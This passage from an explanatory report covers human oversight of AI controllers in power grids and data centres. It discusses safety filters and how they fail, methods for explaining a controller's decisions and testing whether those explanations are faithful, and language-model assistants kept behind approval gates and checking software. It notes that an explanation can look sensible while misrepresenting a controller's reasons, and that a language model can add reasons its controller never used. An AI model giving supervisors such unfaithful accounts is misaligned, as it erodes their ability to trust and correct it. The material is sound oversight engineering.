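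Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discarded actions with low-confidence predictions and checked the rest against a list of limits that the operators had written. It then sent the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. Because this second check ran on separate equipment, it could still block an unsafe command caused by a fault in the remote software or a corrupted message. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site would return to its ordinary rules.

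The designers restricted the system to a narrow operating range, which Google planned to widen as the technology matured. The system used 12% less cooling energy than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% less nine months later. The earlier recommendations had saved around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The tighter limits may explain part of the gap, although the two figures may not share a baseline. Google did not publish how often either check rejected an action, and the energy savings do not show how much the limits mattered for safety.

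Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed that the system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which cut the energy needed for cooling. The safety limits allowed this action but did not explain it to the staff. That is tolerable in a data centre because the company owns all the equipment and can return to its old rules. A grid operator who sees a surprising but permitted action may have to answer for its effects on other companies' plants.

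### RTE's zone controllers

In France, RTE is beginning to include limits that act by themselves in its network planning. It no longer builds every line large enough for the windiest or sunniest hours. When a line would otherwise overload, RTE orders wind and solar plants to reduce their output (curtailment) and compensates the owners. It is installing controllers that can curtail plants across a whole zone (RTE, 2025).

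*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes these controllers, each of which covers about ten substations on the 63 and 90 kV network and acts within seconds. Below the zone controller, substation protection acts in milliseconds as a last resort. Above it, the control room optimises the wider grid from days to minutes ahead, and its operators set the targets that the zone controller uses to work out each cut. Marot and colleagues (2022) had proposed the same three layers, comparing operators to pilots who plan a route and let the autopilot hold it.

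The zone controllers use model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model of the grid to plan a short sequence of actions that keeps the lines within their limits. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan. The limits are part of the calculation that chooses the action, so the controller does not need a separate filter.

*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an earlier RTE design for a local controller in zones with a 12 MW battery. The controller would send orders to the battery and the plants every 5 seconds. It would use a line's emergency rating as well as its permanent one, since a line can carry extra power for a short time. It would have no forecasts, so a higher-level scheduler would simulate possible failures and discharge the battery ahead of an expected overload. *Robust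 MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (2018) simulated a related RTE controller in western France, where new wind farms were expected to congest a line. The controller could curtail 30 MW and use a 15 MW battery. It combined a planned action with a correction proportional to the gap between the measurements and the plan, to keep the line's temperature within its limit despite errors.

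CRE (2025), the French energy regulator, reports RTE's estimate that planning for curtailment made room for 18 GW of new capacity between 2021 and 2024. That avoided about 1.8 billion euros of investment, while curtailment cost about 15 million euros a year. These figures cover the whole curtailment policy, so they don't isolate the effect of the zone controllers. In *Développement des réseaux électriques intelligents* (January 2026), CRE noted that the controllers' deployment was accelerating, but it wants RTE to use storage and flexible demand as well.

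Le Figaro (2026) reported in July that France had issued more than 10,000 curtailment orders since the start of the year, or about 50 a day. The zone controllers may not have issued all of them, but people could hardly approve every order if the number keeps growing.

### Where the method breaks

The barrier condition guarantees safety only in the model, which can be wrong. Suppose a neighbouring line is out for repair and each megawatt at plant A now puts 0.9 MW on the line, but the model still uses 0.6. The permitted 6.7 MW adds 6 MW, and the flow reaches 386 MW, which is within the limit. With *g* = 1, the filter would have permitted 33.3 MW, and the flow would have reached 410 MW, which is over the limit. A small *g* protects against this kind of error.

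A small barrier parameter *g* increases the effect of a steady error, however. Suppose demand adds 1 MW more to the line in every step than the model predicts. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) shows that the guarantee then holds only for a limit loosened by the error divided by *g*. With *g* = 0.2, the limit loosens by 5 MW and the line could carry 405 MW, compared with only 401 MW when *g* = 1. Engineers can set the limit at 395 MW to compensate, but then they give up some of the line's capacity every day.

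Delays are more dangerous. If the filter works in one-minute steps and plant A's output takes six minutes to show up on the line, the filter measures 380 MW six times in a row and permits 4 MW of extra flow each time. When all six increases arrive, the line carries 404 MW. The filter avoids this only if its model includes orders that have been issued but have not yet taken effect. A smaller problem is that nothing is checked between steps. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) solves this by adding a bound on how much the system can change before the next check.

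A frozen sensor does the same damage as a delay but never corrects itself. If the reading stays at 380 MW, the filter permits another 4 MW in every step for as long as the controller requests it. A simple defence is to compare each new reading with the previous prediction and switch to the fallback when they disagree for several steps. France's zone controllers receive measurements and send orders over RTE's existing remote-control network. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (2026) joined simulators of the grid, the communications and the controller to find out whether that network is reliable enough, so that engineers could study communication failures without risking the real grid.

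Limits can also leave out the relevant hazard. A filter that checks only line flow would have missed the rising voltage behind the Iberian blackout. Curtailment can even make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage around them. RTE treats high voltage as a separate problem and plans to install more equipment to reduce it. A flow limit also doesn't cover the N-1 rule unless someone adds it. The line at 380 MW is within its rating, but if a parallel line fails and shifts 40 MW onto it, it will carry 420 MW before the filter's next step.

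Finally, two limits can conflict. Suppose plant A also heats a town and can't go below a certain output in winter. If the line limit requires a larger cut than that allows and plant B is out of service, no action satisfies both limits. The definition of a barrier function rules this out by requiring that every safe state have at least one action that meets the condition, but someone has to check that the real grid satisfies this requirement. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) covers the case where a filter that plans several steps ahead finds no safe plan, which even small model errors can cause. It adds a second calculation that steers the system back towards safety and always has a solution, because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. The paper demonstrates this method only on numerical examples.

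The weights in such a calculation determine whether the town loses heating or the line runs above its rating for ten minutes. Engineers and operators have to set those priorities in advance, because the filter will apply them before anyone can object.

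## Deriving explanations from a controller

A safety filter's output explains only the filter's own corrections, so the reasons for a proposed action have to come from the controller. An optimiser uses prices and limits that operators already understand. For a neural network, engineers have to reconstruct the reasons by changing its inputs, imitating it or simulating its actions. A reconstruction can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers also test its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what determined the controller's choice.

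### The prices inside an optimiser

In the invented case, the optimiser cuts plant B by 240 MW, which costs 7,200 euros an hour. The solver also returns a multiplier for each limit, which is the extra cost of making that limit one unit stricter. The line's multiplier is 120 euros an hour, because a 61st megawatt of relief would require cutting plant B by another 4 MW at 30 euros per MW. Most of the explanation is that the line's limit causes the whole cost, and that a megawatt of relief costs 120 euros from plant B but 133 from plant A.

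Multipliers also show which other limits matter. Suppose plant B can cut its output by only 200 MW. That relieves the line by 50 MW, and plant A has to cut 16.7 MW to provide the rest of the relief, for a total of 7,333 euros an hour. Any further relief would come from plant A at 133 euros an hour per megawatt, and plant B's own limit has a multiplier of about 3 euros an hour per megawatt. A supervisor can see that asking plant B for a larger cut would save at most 133 euros an hour.

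A multiplier can be ambiguous at a boundary. If plant B could fall by exactly 240 MW, the sixtieth megawatt of relief would cost 120 euros and the sixty-first 133, and the solver could report either figure or anything in between. Any mistake in the model also carries over to the explanation. If the plant's boiler has failed but the model assumes it works, the multiplier still describes the calculation correctly, but the calculation no longer matches the real plant.

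Controllers that plan several steps ahead, such as RTE's zone controllers, are harder to explain because the limit behind a decision may not be reached until hours later. Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, studied this in a simulated greenhouse. At 07:45 the air inside was a comfortable 21.9°C, yet the controller turned the heating up to 70%. Their method looked for a limit that could explain the decision, then simulated the morning without the heating. The temperature fell to 17.5°C by 10:30, below the grower's minimum of 18°C, whereas with heating it was 20.2°C. For a similar decision, the explanation from LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple formula around the current inputs, was only that it was cold inside and out.

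The method combines the multipliers with a hand-built map of physical influences (sunshine raises the temperature, ventilation lowers it) and with delayed patterns in past data. It then solves the problem again without the suspected limit. If the first action changes, the limit was a cause. Naagarajan and colleagues scored the explanations from 0 to 1 by their similarity to reference explanations that people had written:

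| | Greenhouse | Building heating and cooling | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, same settings everywhere | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| New method after tuning for the plant | Not applicable | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The tuning adjusts the cut-off above which a multiplier counts as evidence that a limit matters. The large gain from tuning is encouraging, but it also means that a company could install the system with a slightly wrong cut-off and get fluent but poor explanations. In up to 45% of greenhouse cases, the method attributed an action to current conditions when a forecast had caused it, which is the mistake it was meant to prevent. Seven experts, none of them a plant operator, rated the explanations' accuracy at 3.3 out of 5 on average and disagreed widely.

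### Why not the other plant?

A supervisor who expected the controller to choose plant A will want to know why it did not. The simplest answer is a contrast. The computer solves the problem again without plant B and reports that using plant A alone would cost 800 euros an hour more.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the controller to choose plant A. Plant A's relief would have to cost less than plant B's 120 euros per megawatt, so plant A's price would have to fall below 72 euros (0.6 × 120) or its effect rise above 0.67 (80 ÷ 120). The same reasoning gives thresholds for plant B.

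| Change that makes plant A cheaper | Present value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price at plant A | 80 euros | 72 euros |
| Greater effect of plant A on the line | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Higher price at plant B | 30 euros | 33.3 euros |
| Smaller effect of plant B on the line | 0.25 | 0.225 |

All four thresholds are about 10% away from the present values. The effects are estimated with a model of the grid, so an ordinary modelling error could reverse the choice. The recommendation "lower plant B by 240 MW" would not show this by itself. A counterfactual can also test the operator's preference for small changes in output. If every megawatt of change at either plant carried a risk charge of 5.7 euros an hour, the two plans would cost the same. An operator who thinks the charge should be higher has a good reason to override the recommendation.

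Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) distinguish three kinds of counterfactual in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*. A price of exactly 72 euros is a weak counterfactual, because the two plants tie and the solver may still return plant B. Any price below 72 euros is a strong one, since every optimal plan then uses plant A. A relative counterfactual requires only that plant A's plan meet a cost target. For a target of 7,500 euros an hour, a price of 75 euros is enough. On realistic problems with many changeable numbers, weak and strong counterfactuals appear too hard to compute, but a relative one takes about as long as solving the original problem.

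Switching is much harder to explain this way because a breaker is either open or closed. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) proved in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* that finding counterfactuals for such yes-or-no problems belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than solving the problems themselves, even if only one limit may change. Their algorithms needed up to a few hours for problems with up to 40 items, and a regional grid has far more than 40 breakers. The contrast is the practical choice for switching decisions because it only requires forcing the alternative and solving once more. Kurtz and colleagues recommend using both the contrast and counterfactuals.

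Someone also has to decide which inputs the counterfactual may change. The threshold for plant A's price is useful to the plant's owner. A grid operator with 20 minutes left can change neither the price nor the effect. The operator would learn more from a counterfactual about something that might have changed since the last measurement, such as how far plant B can actually reduce its output.

### Dividing an effect among its causes

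Optimisers have prices and limits to examine, but a neural network does not. A common approach is to score each input by how much it contributed to the result. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which economists first used to divide a joint profit fairly among partners. If *F* is the set of all *n* factors and *v*(*S*) is the result when only the factors in the set *S* are present, the share of factor *i* is

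share(*i*) = sum over all sets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The second bracket is the difference that adding factor *i* to the set *S* makes. The first bracket weights the sets so that every order in which the factors could be added counts equally.

Suppose the 60 MW overload has two causes, unexpected wind and extra load. With neither there is no overload, wind alone causes 40 MW, load alone causes 10 MW, and both together cause 60 MW. If wind is counted first it adds 40 MW, and if it is counted second it adds 60 − 10 = 50 MW, so its share is the average, 45 MW. Load adds 10 MW if counted first and 20 MW if counted second, so its share is 15 MW. The shares add up to the overload, and the extra 10 MW that appears only when both are present is split equally.

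To explain the controller rather than the overload, the same formula has to use the controller's action as the result. The optimiser cuts plant B by four times the overload, so the four results are 0, 160, 40 and 240 MW, and wind accounts for 180 MW of the cut and load for 60 MW. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates three things that the formula can explain about a learned controller: its actions, their consequences and its predictions of those consequences. Confusing them produces misleading explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that scores for a controller's predictions of future reward are unrelated to how it acts or performs.

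Removing a factor is also not straightforward, because a network needs a number for every input. SHAP, the usual software method, replaces missing inputs by averaging over other plausible values, which may come from situations irrelevant to the decision. *The Explanation Game* (2025) shows how this can give an influential input a score of zero. In an invented example, a controller cuts a plant's output by 10 MW whenever a certain line is closed, whatever the wind. When the line is open, it cuts output by 40 MW in low wind and not at all in high wind. All four combinations are equally common. If the line is closed and the wind is high, the cut is 10 MW, and SHAP gives the line a score of zero even though its being closed is enough to determine the cut.

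The average cut is 15 MW. Knowing only that the line is closed gives 10 MW, and knowing only that the wind is high gives an average of 5 MW. Adding the line first changes the result by −5 MW and adding it second changes it by +5 MW, so its share is zero. The wind's share is −5 MW. Yet opening the line would reduce the cut from 10 MW to zero, while a change in the wind would have no effect. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that such misleading cases exist for arbitrarily many models.

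The gradient is a score that takes less computation, and it measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied it to a single simulated aircraft that had to fly around a circular no-fly zone by turning left or right by 5 degrees or keeping its heading. The zone's position scored highest as the aircraft passed it, and the target scored highest later, which is what an air traffic controller would hope to see.

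The result is weaker than it looks because the scores measure what changes the network's predicted reward, not what makes it turn left instead of right. The zone also stayed in the same place in the set-up, so that input would never have changed during training, and the network's sensitivity to a different position is close to arbitrary.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a tool factory's compressed-air system in a simulator based on two weeks of measurements. On one representative day of real demand, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. They compared gradients over 800 random states with SHAP scores over 120. Both methods ranked air pressure as the most important input and usually ranked the demand forecast second. With three compressors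 and a three-step forecast, however, SHAP ranked the state of one compressor above the first forecast value. The gradients reversed that order, and a supervisor would have no way to tell which ranking was right.

They also tested the controller more directly by holding the pressure at five fixed values and raising the forecast demand step by step. The controller ran the compressors harder as demand rose, and its output jumped where another machine switched on. An engineer needs no theory of fair shares to compare the resulting curves with what the plant should do.

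### A tree that imitates the controller

A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. To explain a neural network, engineers record its choices in many situations and fit a tree that reproduces as many of them as possible. In TAPAS, a European air traffic project, Valle, Lema and colleagues used such a tree to list arguments for and against a decision to delay a flight (*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*).

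Suppose engineers fit a tree to the optimiser in the invented case, using records from months when plant B cost 30 euros. The tree could reproduce every choice with a single test, selecting plant A if it costs less than 72 euros and plant B otherwise. But if plant B's price rises to 35 euros, its relief costs 140 euros per megawatt and the optimiser switches to plant A, while the tree still selects plant B. More records would produce a larger tree with tests for both prices, but each test would still compare one quantity with a fixed number. Because the optimiser compares two ratios, the tree can only approximate the boundary between the two choices in steps.

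Errors can also build up over time. If a tree makes one unusual choice, the grid moves into a state that the network would never have reached and that the records don't cover. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard remedy in which the tree also acts during data collection. The engineers record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, add those records to the training data and fit the tree again.

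The most relevant grid experiment is *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026). It trained a neural network to choose among 219 switching actions on a simulated grid with 14 substations, then fitted a decision tree with 100 possible outcomes to the network's choices. It used only states in which some line carried more than 85% of its rating, because most records from a calm grid would show situations that needed no action. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9%.

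They then let each controller run the grid alone for up to three simulated weeks, 100 times:

| | Match with the network's preferred action | Runs that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No action | n/a | 3 |
| Neural network | n/a | 37 |
| Decision tree, 199 nodes | 78.3% | 59 |
| Random forest, 190,628 nodes | 63.3% | 59 |

A random forest is a collection of trees that vote, 100 of them in this case. The tree did better than the network it imitated, which makes it promising as a controller but casts doubt on it as an explanation of the network. The two also differ in their most important input, which was the loading of one line for the network and, for the tree, which busbar (the common conductor inside a substation) a particular piece of equipment was connected to. An operator who read the tree to understand the network would mostly see the right actions but would misunderstand the reasons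 for them.

### Splitting the reward

Engineers usually build a learned controller's reward from several parts. The grid reward used by Marzari and colleagues adds points for keeping the grid running, for spare capacity on the lines and for low cost, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Reward decomposition keeps those parts separate. The expected total *Q* of an action is the average, over possible futures, of

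sum over parts *k* and time steps *t* of *γ*^*t* × reward(*t*, *k*)

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a learned controller in the invented case loses one point for every 1,000 euros an hour and one point for every 100 MW of movement. Considering only the first hour:

| | Plant A | Plant B | Advantage of plant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −8.0 | −7.2 | −0.8 |
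| Movement | −1.0 | −2.4 | +1.4 |
| Total | −9.0 | −9.6 | +0.6 |

This controller chooses plant A because the smaller movement outweighs the higher cost. The breakdown shows the supervisor both the trade-off and the weights. Someone who thinks that avoiding 100 MW of movement is not worth 1,000 euros can object to the weight itself, and that objection would apply to many decisions.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the total by time, showing when the controller expects each reward. This matters for actions that cost money now to prevent an overload in an hour. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the total both ways for a controller that keeps the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels, where raising one level can disturb the other. They obtained the rewards by simulating the future instead of relying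 on the network's estimates.

Simulating is safer than splitting a network's reward predictions into parts, because a network can act reasonably and still predict badly. In Dmitruka and Freivalds' experiment, the part of the network that predicted future rewards accounted for only about 15% of the variation in those rewards at the end of training. Splitting its predictions into parts would have produced a tidy table based on a mostly wrong forecast.

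The method gives no information about anything the reward leaves out, such as a failed boiler, and it does not help an outsider who does not know the reward. For such cases, *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (2025) looks for a simple objective that would have produced the controller's recorded behaviour. A controller that keeps choosing plant A at the prices above behaves as if each megawatt of movement cost at least 5.7 euros. In the greenhouse tests by Naagarajan and colleagues, a method of this kind scored 0.35, between the scores of LIME and their own method.

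### Simulating the consequences

An operator can also judge an action by its predicted effects. The computer simulates the next hour from the grid's present state and a forecast, once without any action and once with the proposed one. In the invented example, the line would carry 460 MW without any action and 400 MW with plant B's output lowered by 240 MW.

This works for any controller, including a network that nobody understands. It shows that an action works but doesn't explain why the controller chose it over others that would also work. For example, lowering plant A by 100 MW would also leave the line at 400 MW.

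The simulation's accuracy also depends on its forecast. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, planned switching actions for a simulated grid with 118 substations, then changed the wind output without updating the plans. In two versions, all wind farms produced 10% more or 10% less, and in two others, output rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with potentially disastrous overloads. A supervisor who saw only the simulation with the original forecast could not have told the robust actions from the fragile ones. Simulating each proposal under several forecasts would separate them, but would take several times as much computation.

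Supervisors may want to compare the proposal with a loosely described alternative, such as a more cautious version of the same plan. Kim and colleagues quantify such requests by moving each new action only part of the way from the previous action to the one the controller ordered. If the controller orders a cut of 240 MW at plant B and the cautious version moves halfway at each step, the cut starts at 120 MW, then grows to 180 and 210 MW. This relieves the line by 30, 45 and 52.5 MW, and the simulation shows whether the relief arrives in time.

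Some controllers simulate many alternatives anyway, and an explanation can reuse them. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, used a program that separates aircraft by generating many sets of routes, scoring each by its conflicts, length and number of turns, and varying the better ones. They drew all the routes it had tried as a heat map, with safe areas in green and conflicts in red. A second display showed the solution step by step, together with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still avoid a conflict, which marks the deadline for a decision. A blank area on the heat map may be dangerous or just untried, because the program mostly searches near good solutions.

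### Testing faithfulness

The usual test of an imitation is the share of decisions on which it matches the controller in situations kept out of training. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) calls this share fidelity and measures it over 20,000 decisions. Fidelity is easy to compute but can be badly misleading. Suppose a tree matches a controller on 970 of 1,000 decisions, but the other 30 were the only emergencies. The tree scores 97% even though it matches the controller in none of the emergencies. If the controller leaves the grid alone outside emergencies, a tree that never acts would score the same.

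Engineers therefore have to test the tree separately on many emergencies. Even if it had matched the controller in all 30 emergencies, a true error rate of almost 10% would still be consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 emergencies without a mismatch. Real grids do not have that many emergencies, so most have to come from a simulator. Dmitruka and Freivalds' 78.3%, measured on heavily loaded states, is more informative about their tree than 97% over a whole year would be.

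Matching single decisions is not enough either, because a controller's actions change the situations it faces next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree to a network that balanced a pole on a cart. On recorded states, the tree's forces closely matched the network's. When the tree balanced the pole itself, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, where the network had made smooth corrections. In a power plant, such switching would wear out valves. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) therefore requires an imitation to make the whole system respond as it does under the original controller. A tree that keeps the grid running in 59 runs where the network manages 37 fails this requirement, even though it performs better.

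Explanations that name causes need a different test, in which engineers change the named cause and run the controller again. According to the explanation in the invented case, the optimiser would choose plant A below 72 euros. This holds, because the optimiser still cuts plant B by 240 MW at 73 euros and cuts plant A by 100 MW at 71. The test also reveals the error in the invented Shapley example. Changing the wind does not change the 10 MW cut, although the wind has the only nonzero score, and opening the line removes the cut.

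Judging an explanation by whether it makes physical sense tests the controller and the explanation together. Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to a compressor controller after only five rounds of training, and SHAP ranked one compressor's state as the most important input, ahead of the pressure. They present this as a sign that explanations mean little for poorly trained controllers. But the ranking may equally be correct, since a badly trained controller may really respond to the wrong input. A supervisor would want to know that, and a method that always ranked pressure first would look more plausible but would not reveal it.

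The word "faithfulness" causes confusion here. Naagarajan and colleagues use it for the share of statements that current readings support. Their own method scores 0.31 in the greenhouse, partly because a correct explanation about tomorrow's cold weather lowers its score, while simple templates that repeat the readings score close to 1. A buyer who compares products by faithfulness needs to know what each score measures.

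### Computing time

The methods differ enormously in the work they need for one explanation.

| Method | Work for each explanation |
|---|---|
| Multipliers | None beyond solving the problem |
| Contrast with a named alternative | One more solution |
| Relative counterfactual with continuous quantities | About one more solution, according to Kurtz and colleagues |
| Counterfactual for yes-or-no decisions | Up to a few hours for 40 items, according to Engelhardt and colleagues |
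| Exact Shapley values | 2^*n* results for *n* factors |
| Imitation tree | Training beforehand, then a few comparisons |
| Reward decomposition | One estimate for each part of the reward, or one simulation for each action |
| Simulated consequences | One simulation for each action and forecast |

The computation needed for Shapley values grows the fastest as factors are added. Exact values require a result for every combination of factors, so two factors need four results, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. If each result takes a simulation of 3 milliseconds, about the time per step in Dmitruka and Freivalds' runs on their small grid, ten factors take 3 seconds and twenty take 52 minutes. Software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of the combinations, which adds sampling error.

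For most of the other methods, computing takes little of the time before the decision deadline. Naagarajan and colleagues needed 0.7 to 1.4 seconds for each explanation, and more than half of that went to the language model that put the result into words. Testing the suspected limit took 80 to 150 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for a supervisor who needs six minutes to read and decide. Full calculations on a national grid take far longer, but they can be run the day before. A counterfactual that takes hours is too slow 20 minutes before an overload, but it can be used for a plan that the supervisor approves in the morning, as long as the forecast holds.

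### Controllers that people can read

All these difficulties come from using one system to decide and another to explain. An alternative is to use a controller whose rules people can read. Those rules are then the explanation, so it is necessarily faithful to the controller.

Many chemical plants already run on recipes that engineers wrote, with simple controllers that hold each temperature or flow at its target. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) keeps the recipe and uses learning only to tune its numbers. This needs much less data than training a network from scratch and handles safety limits better. In the invented case, the recipe might be "lower plant B by 4 MW for each megawatt of overload, up to 200 MW, then use plant A", with learning allowed to adjust only the 4 and the 200. The supervisor can read the whole rule,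 but this method would never find that a different connection in a substation could relieve the line without changing either plant's output.

Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree is a more ambitious case, since it does choose switching actions and did better than its neural teacher. On this grid, the forest lasted no longer than the tree, despite having almost a thousand times as many nodes. The neural network was at a disadvantage in the comparison because Dmitruka and Freivalds trained it only briefly and it still chose partly at random among actions it rated similarly, while the tree always made the same choice in the same state. A better-trained network might win. The grid is also small, and in one run the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its rating. Dmitruka and Freivalds regard the tree as a candidate controller that still needs safety filters.

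Decision trees can also become too large to read. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 tests each, or about 4,200 when allowed more levels. A computer can still check every path through such a tree against a safety rule, but no supervisor will read it during an overload.

Even a small decision tree can leave out why an action works. In Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree, the branch that covers 89.6% of the samples always prescribes the same reconfiguration of one substation. An operator can follow the tests that lead to that branch and still not know why the reconfiguration relieves the grid, because that depends on how the power flows afterwards, which only a simulation shows.

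Explaining afterwards makes most sense when the best action is hard to find but easy to check, as with switching on a large grid. A trained network can search thousands of combinations and propose one, and a simple, readable rule can then decide whether to use it. Fuxjäger and colleagues built a system close to this. A trained network proposes switching actions, an optimiser proposes changes in plant output, and the system simulates both and chooses the one that lowers the highest line loading more. The operator sets one number to favour either switching or changes in plant output. At the middle setting, the plans left 0.4% of the congestion that would have occurred with no action, and they changed plant output about a fifth as much as plans without switching.

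Nobody can explain why the network proposed a particular switching action, but the system chose it over the alternative by comparing two simulated numbers, and the supervisor can repeat that comparison. For recurring decisions with few options, such as ordering reserves or cutting one of two plants, there is little reason to accept even that much opacity, because an optimiser or a short decision tree is usually good enough. Engineers should have to show that a network does measurably better in emergencies before using one instead.

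## Language models that explain and propose control actions

Multipliers, Shapley values and simulated forecasts help only supervisors who know which to ask for and how to read them. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could remove the need for that knowledge because operators can question it in ordinary words. It can put another controller's computed reasons into sentences, or it can call simulation tools to plan studies and propose actions itself. Its mistakes can misinform the supervisor about another system's decision and, if it also proposes actions, can lead to the wrong action being taken.

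### Answering questions about a controller

TalkToAgent, which Kim and colleagues built for their water-tank controller, only explains the controller's actions. One language model reads the operator's question and selects a method, such as Shapley values, a breakdown of the expected reward or a comparison with an alternative. Ordinary software does the calculation and draws a graph, which another language model describes. If the operator asks why the plant doesn't use a simple on-off controller, further language models write a program for that controller, check it against the request and correct it if it fails.

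Kim and colleagues tested the selection step with 90 questions. GPT-4.1, the best of four models, chose the right method 97.5% of the time with a few worked examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model was right 85.0% of the time without examples. These results are good, but they cover only the step before the explanation. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations by reading a few of them.

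The language model can introduce new errors when it writes the text. TalkToAgent instructs the explaining model to relate the results to how the tanks work. The Shapley values might show that the water level in one tank had the most influence on a pump, but any physical reason given for this comes from the model's general knowledge, not from the controller. In the invented case, the computed relief costs are 120 euros per megawatt at plant B and 133 at plant A. A language model could report these correctly and add that plant B is also more dependable, which sounds reasonable but was not part of the optimiser's calculation.

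### Planning studies with simulation tools

Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe how RTE, their employer, could use language models to run grid studies. A study usually starts with a question, such as which failures would overload a line. An analyst gathers data, makes assumptions, runs simulations and repeats this as results come in. In the proposed system, a planning model splits the request into steps and shows the plan to the user. After the user approves it, other models carry out the steps with simulation tools. The user approves again when the study enters a new round.

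Picault and Goubet list seven requirements. The system must work with different tools and data sources, break a request into steps, remember the state of the study, handle large results, keep a record that others can audit, give each user only the tools that suit their role, and let experts validate the work in critical situations.

RTE connects language models to its simulator through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. Most such connections don't carry changes over from one call to the next, so a model could open a line in one call and then simulate a failure on a grid where that line is still closed. RTE's version therefore keeps the modified grid in memory throughout the session. A full set of N-1 results is also too long for a language model to process at once, so the software applies a rule that filters out limit violations classed as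 unimportant. Users can still request the details, but the rule determines which violations they see first.

In early tests on standard grids and on RTE's full-size grids, the system loaded a network, simulated a failure and retrieved the results. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often it succeeds.

Splitting the work among several models may not help. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico et al., 2026) tested seven language models on grid simulations that had no solution because the grid lacked voltage support. Each model had to find adjustments that made the simulation solvable, in 46 cases on each of two grids. Models that could use tools and see the effect of each adjustment generally did better than models that had to list all their actions at once. Teams of three models cost more and did not consistently beat a single model with tools. The researchers ran each case only once,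 and they counted a case as solved even if some voltages were outside the normal range.

### From request to log

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant built for a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. An operator might want to know, for example, what would happen if a certain line failed at 18:00.

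1. The operator types the question into the control-room dashboard.
2. The language model plans the next step. It can return only a final answer or a command that names a tool and the values to use, here the line and the hour.
3. Separate software, which the model cannot bypass, checks the command. It accepts only nine approved tools, rejects impossible dates and allows at most five steps.
4. Simulating a line failure is one of three tools that need the operator's approval. The approval covers only this tool with these values, works once and expires after five minutes.
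5. A conventional program calculates the power flows and returns labelled facts, each with its unit, time and source.
6. The language model writes the answer but refers to each fact by its label, and the checking software inserts the numbers. If the model has typed a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a standard summary.
7. The software logs every command, approval, result and answer.

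None of the nine tools can operate equipment, so the approval in step 4 only starts a calculation. A proposal to change the real grid would need another approval after the simulation, once the operator can see the predicted effects.

eGridGPT, a control-room assistant from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies), follows that order. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe a language model that combines the operator's question with live grid data and drafts suggestions. A digital twin, which is a simulation that follows the state of the real grid, then tests them. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communication link, and a further check removes any suggestion that could cause a major disruption. The operator chooses from what is left, and eGridGPT cannot carry out the choice. This protects the operator from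 many bad suggestions, but if the digital twin is out of date, it may also hide a good one.

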